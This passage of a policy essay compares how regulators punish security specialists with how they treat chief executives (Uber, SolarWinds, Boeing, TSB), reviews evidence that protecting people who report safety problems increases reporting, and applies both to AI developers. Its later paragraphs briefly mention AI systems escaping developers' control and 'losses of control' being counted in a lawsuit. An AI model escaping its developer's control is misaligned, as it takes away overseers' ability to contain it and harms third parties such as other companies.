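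A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the commission and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025. Trial evidence indicated that Travis Kalanick, the chief executive in 2016, had known about and approved the payment. Prosecutors never charged him. The judge said at sentencing that he thought Kalanick was just as culpable.

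Sullivan was convicted of hiding the breach from an investigator, not of being hacked or having poor defences, so a safety officer who reports honestly has little to fear from his conviction. But a security chief's name is on the messages, while a chief executive can say that he relied on his expert.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds was more worrying for honest specialists. In addition to the shareholder suit over the hacking of the company's customers, the commission in October 2023 sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who led its security, for misleading investors. It did not sue the person who was chief executive at the time of the attack. Much of its evidence came from presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had frankly described the company's weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let one continue, over a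 statement on the company's website that described its security as better than those documents suggested. The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

The commission had a reasonable point, because investors should be able to rely on a company's public description of its security. But a specialist reading the complaint might conclude that it is safer not to put bad news in writing. A safety executive at an AI developer might draw the same lesson, since they also write candid assessments for colleagues and contribute to public claims. A law could reduce the problem by preventing internal warnings from being used against the people who wrote them, while still holding liable anyone who knowingly approved a false public statement.

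The pattern also appears in aviation and in British banking:

| Case | Specialist | Chief executive at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Mark Forkner, a senior test pilot, charged with deceiving the regulator; a jury acquitted him in 2022 | Dennis Muilenburg, dismissed; paid $1 million in 2022 to settle claims that he misled investors |
| Uber's 2016 breach | Joe Sullivan, convicted | Travis Kalanick, never charged |
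| SolarWinds attack | Timothy Brown, sued; case dropped | Kevin Thompson, not sued |
| TSB bank's failed computer upgrade, 2018 | Carlos Abarca, chief information officer, fined £81,620 | Paul Pester, resigned; no public penalty |

Four well-known cases are not a fair sample, and in each of them somebody had a reason to scrutinize the specialist. Abarca's job was to make sure that TSB's supplier was ready to run the new system, and regulators found that he had not obtained enough assurance of this. His fine is a good example of the British regime working as Parliament intended. But there are few known cases so far in which an authority punished a chief executive for the risk he or she chose to take.

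Regulators have pursued chief executives mainly for dishonesty or interference, and dishonesty is much easier to prove than bad judgment about risk. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to unmask a whistleblower. They later banned him and fined him again for approving a letter to the Financial Conduct Authority that misdescribed his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. A tribunal set the second fine at about £1.1 million.

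AI developers could easily repeat the pattern. A law that exposed only OpenAI's head of preparedness would punish someone who could not have stopped the release. Any personal duty should therefore include the chief executive from the start. Anthropic's joint approval of Risk Reports makes it harder for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to blame each other.

### Whether protection brings in reports

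Aviation has the longest experience of waiving penalties in exchange for safety reports. In 1975 the American aviation regulator invited pilots and controllers to report unsafe events, but few trusted a body that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. People who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

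Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its air traffic controllers had been reporting about 15 incidents a year in which aircraft came too close together or something similar went wrong. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people who reported from punishment and made it an offence to reveal their identities. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. Incidents cannot have become sixty times more common, so controllers must have been leaving most of them unreported.

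The number of reported accidents can mislead in either direction, because it depends on people's willingness to report as well as on how many accidents happen. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared hospital units and found that those with more open leaders recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to mention mistakes, not more careless. A board that punished an AI team for reporting more escapes than other teams might therefore be punishing the team it could trust most. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, raised a similar concern during the Boeing door panel investigation. She told senators in 2024 that focusing on the names of individual factory workers might discourage others from talking to her staff.

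This evidence concerns pilots, controllers and nurses, who make slips and usually gain nothing from them. Executives, by contrast, often know about a danger because a subordinate has reported it, and they may profit from ignoring it. Immunity would probably have made no difference to the OpenAI executives who set aside the two employees' emails about monitoring.

The closest test of protection for executives comes from price-fixing. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation starts, or the executives who cooperate. Nathan Miller found in 2009 that cartel discoveries rose after the change and later fell below their earlier level. He took this as a sign that the policy exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. Protection persuaded these executives to confess partly because they knew a rival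 might confess first and leave them facing prosecution.

Regulators cannot count on rivals to report an AI developer's escapes, because these happen on the developer's own computers. But employees, outside evaluators and victims such as Hugging Face can reveal an escape before the executives do. An amnesty for leaders who report quickly might work if these witnesses and victims had a safe way to go to a regulator, and if executives feared the penalty for staying silent.

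California's suit against OpenAI relies on the company's own count of its losses of control. A rival that had counted less carefully would have given the state less evidence. To encourage careful reporting, a state could agree not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence against the company or the engineers who wrote it. The state could still prove the same facts from other records, and an executive who had delayed the report or removed something from it would get no protection.
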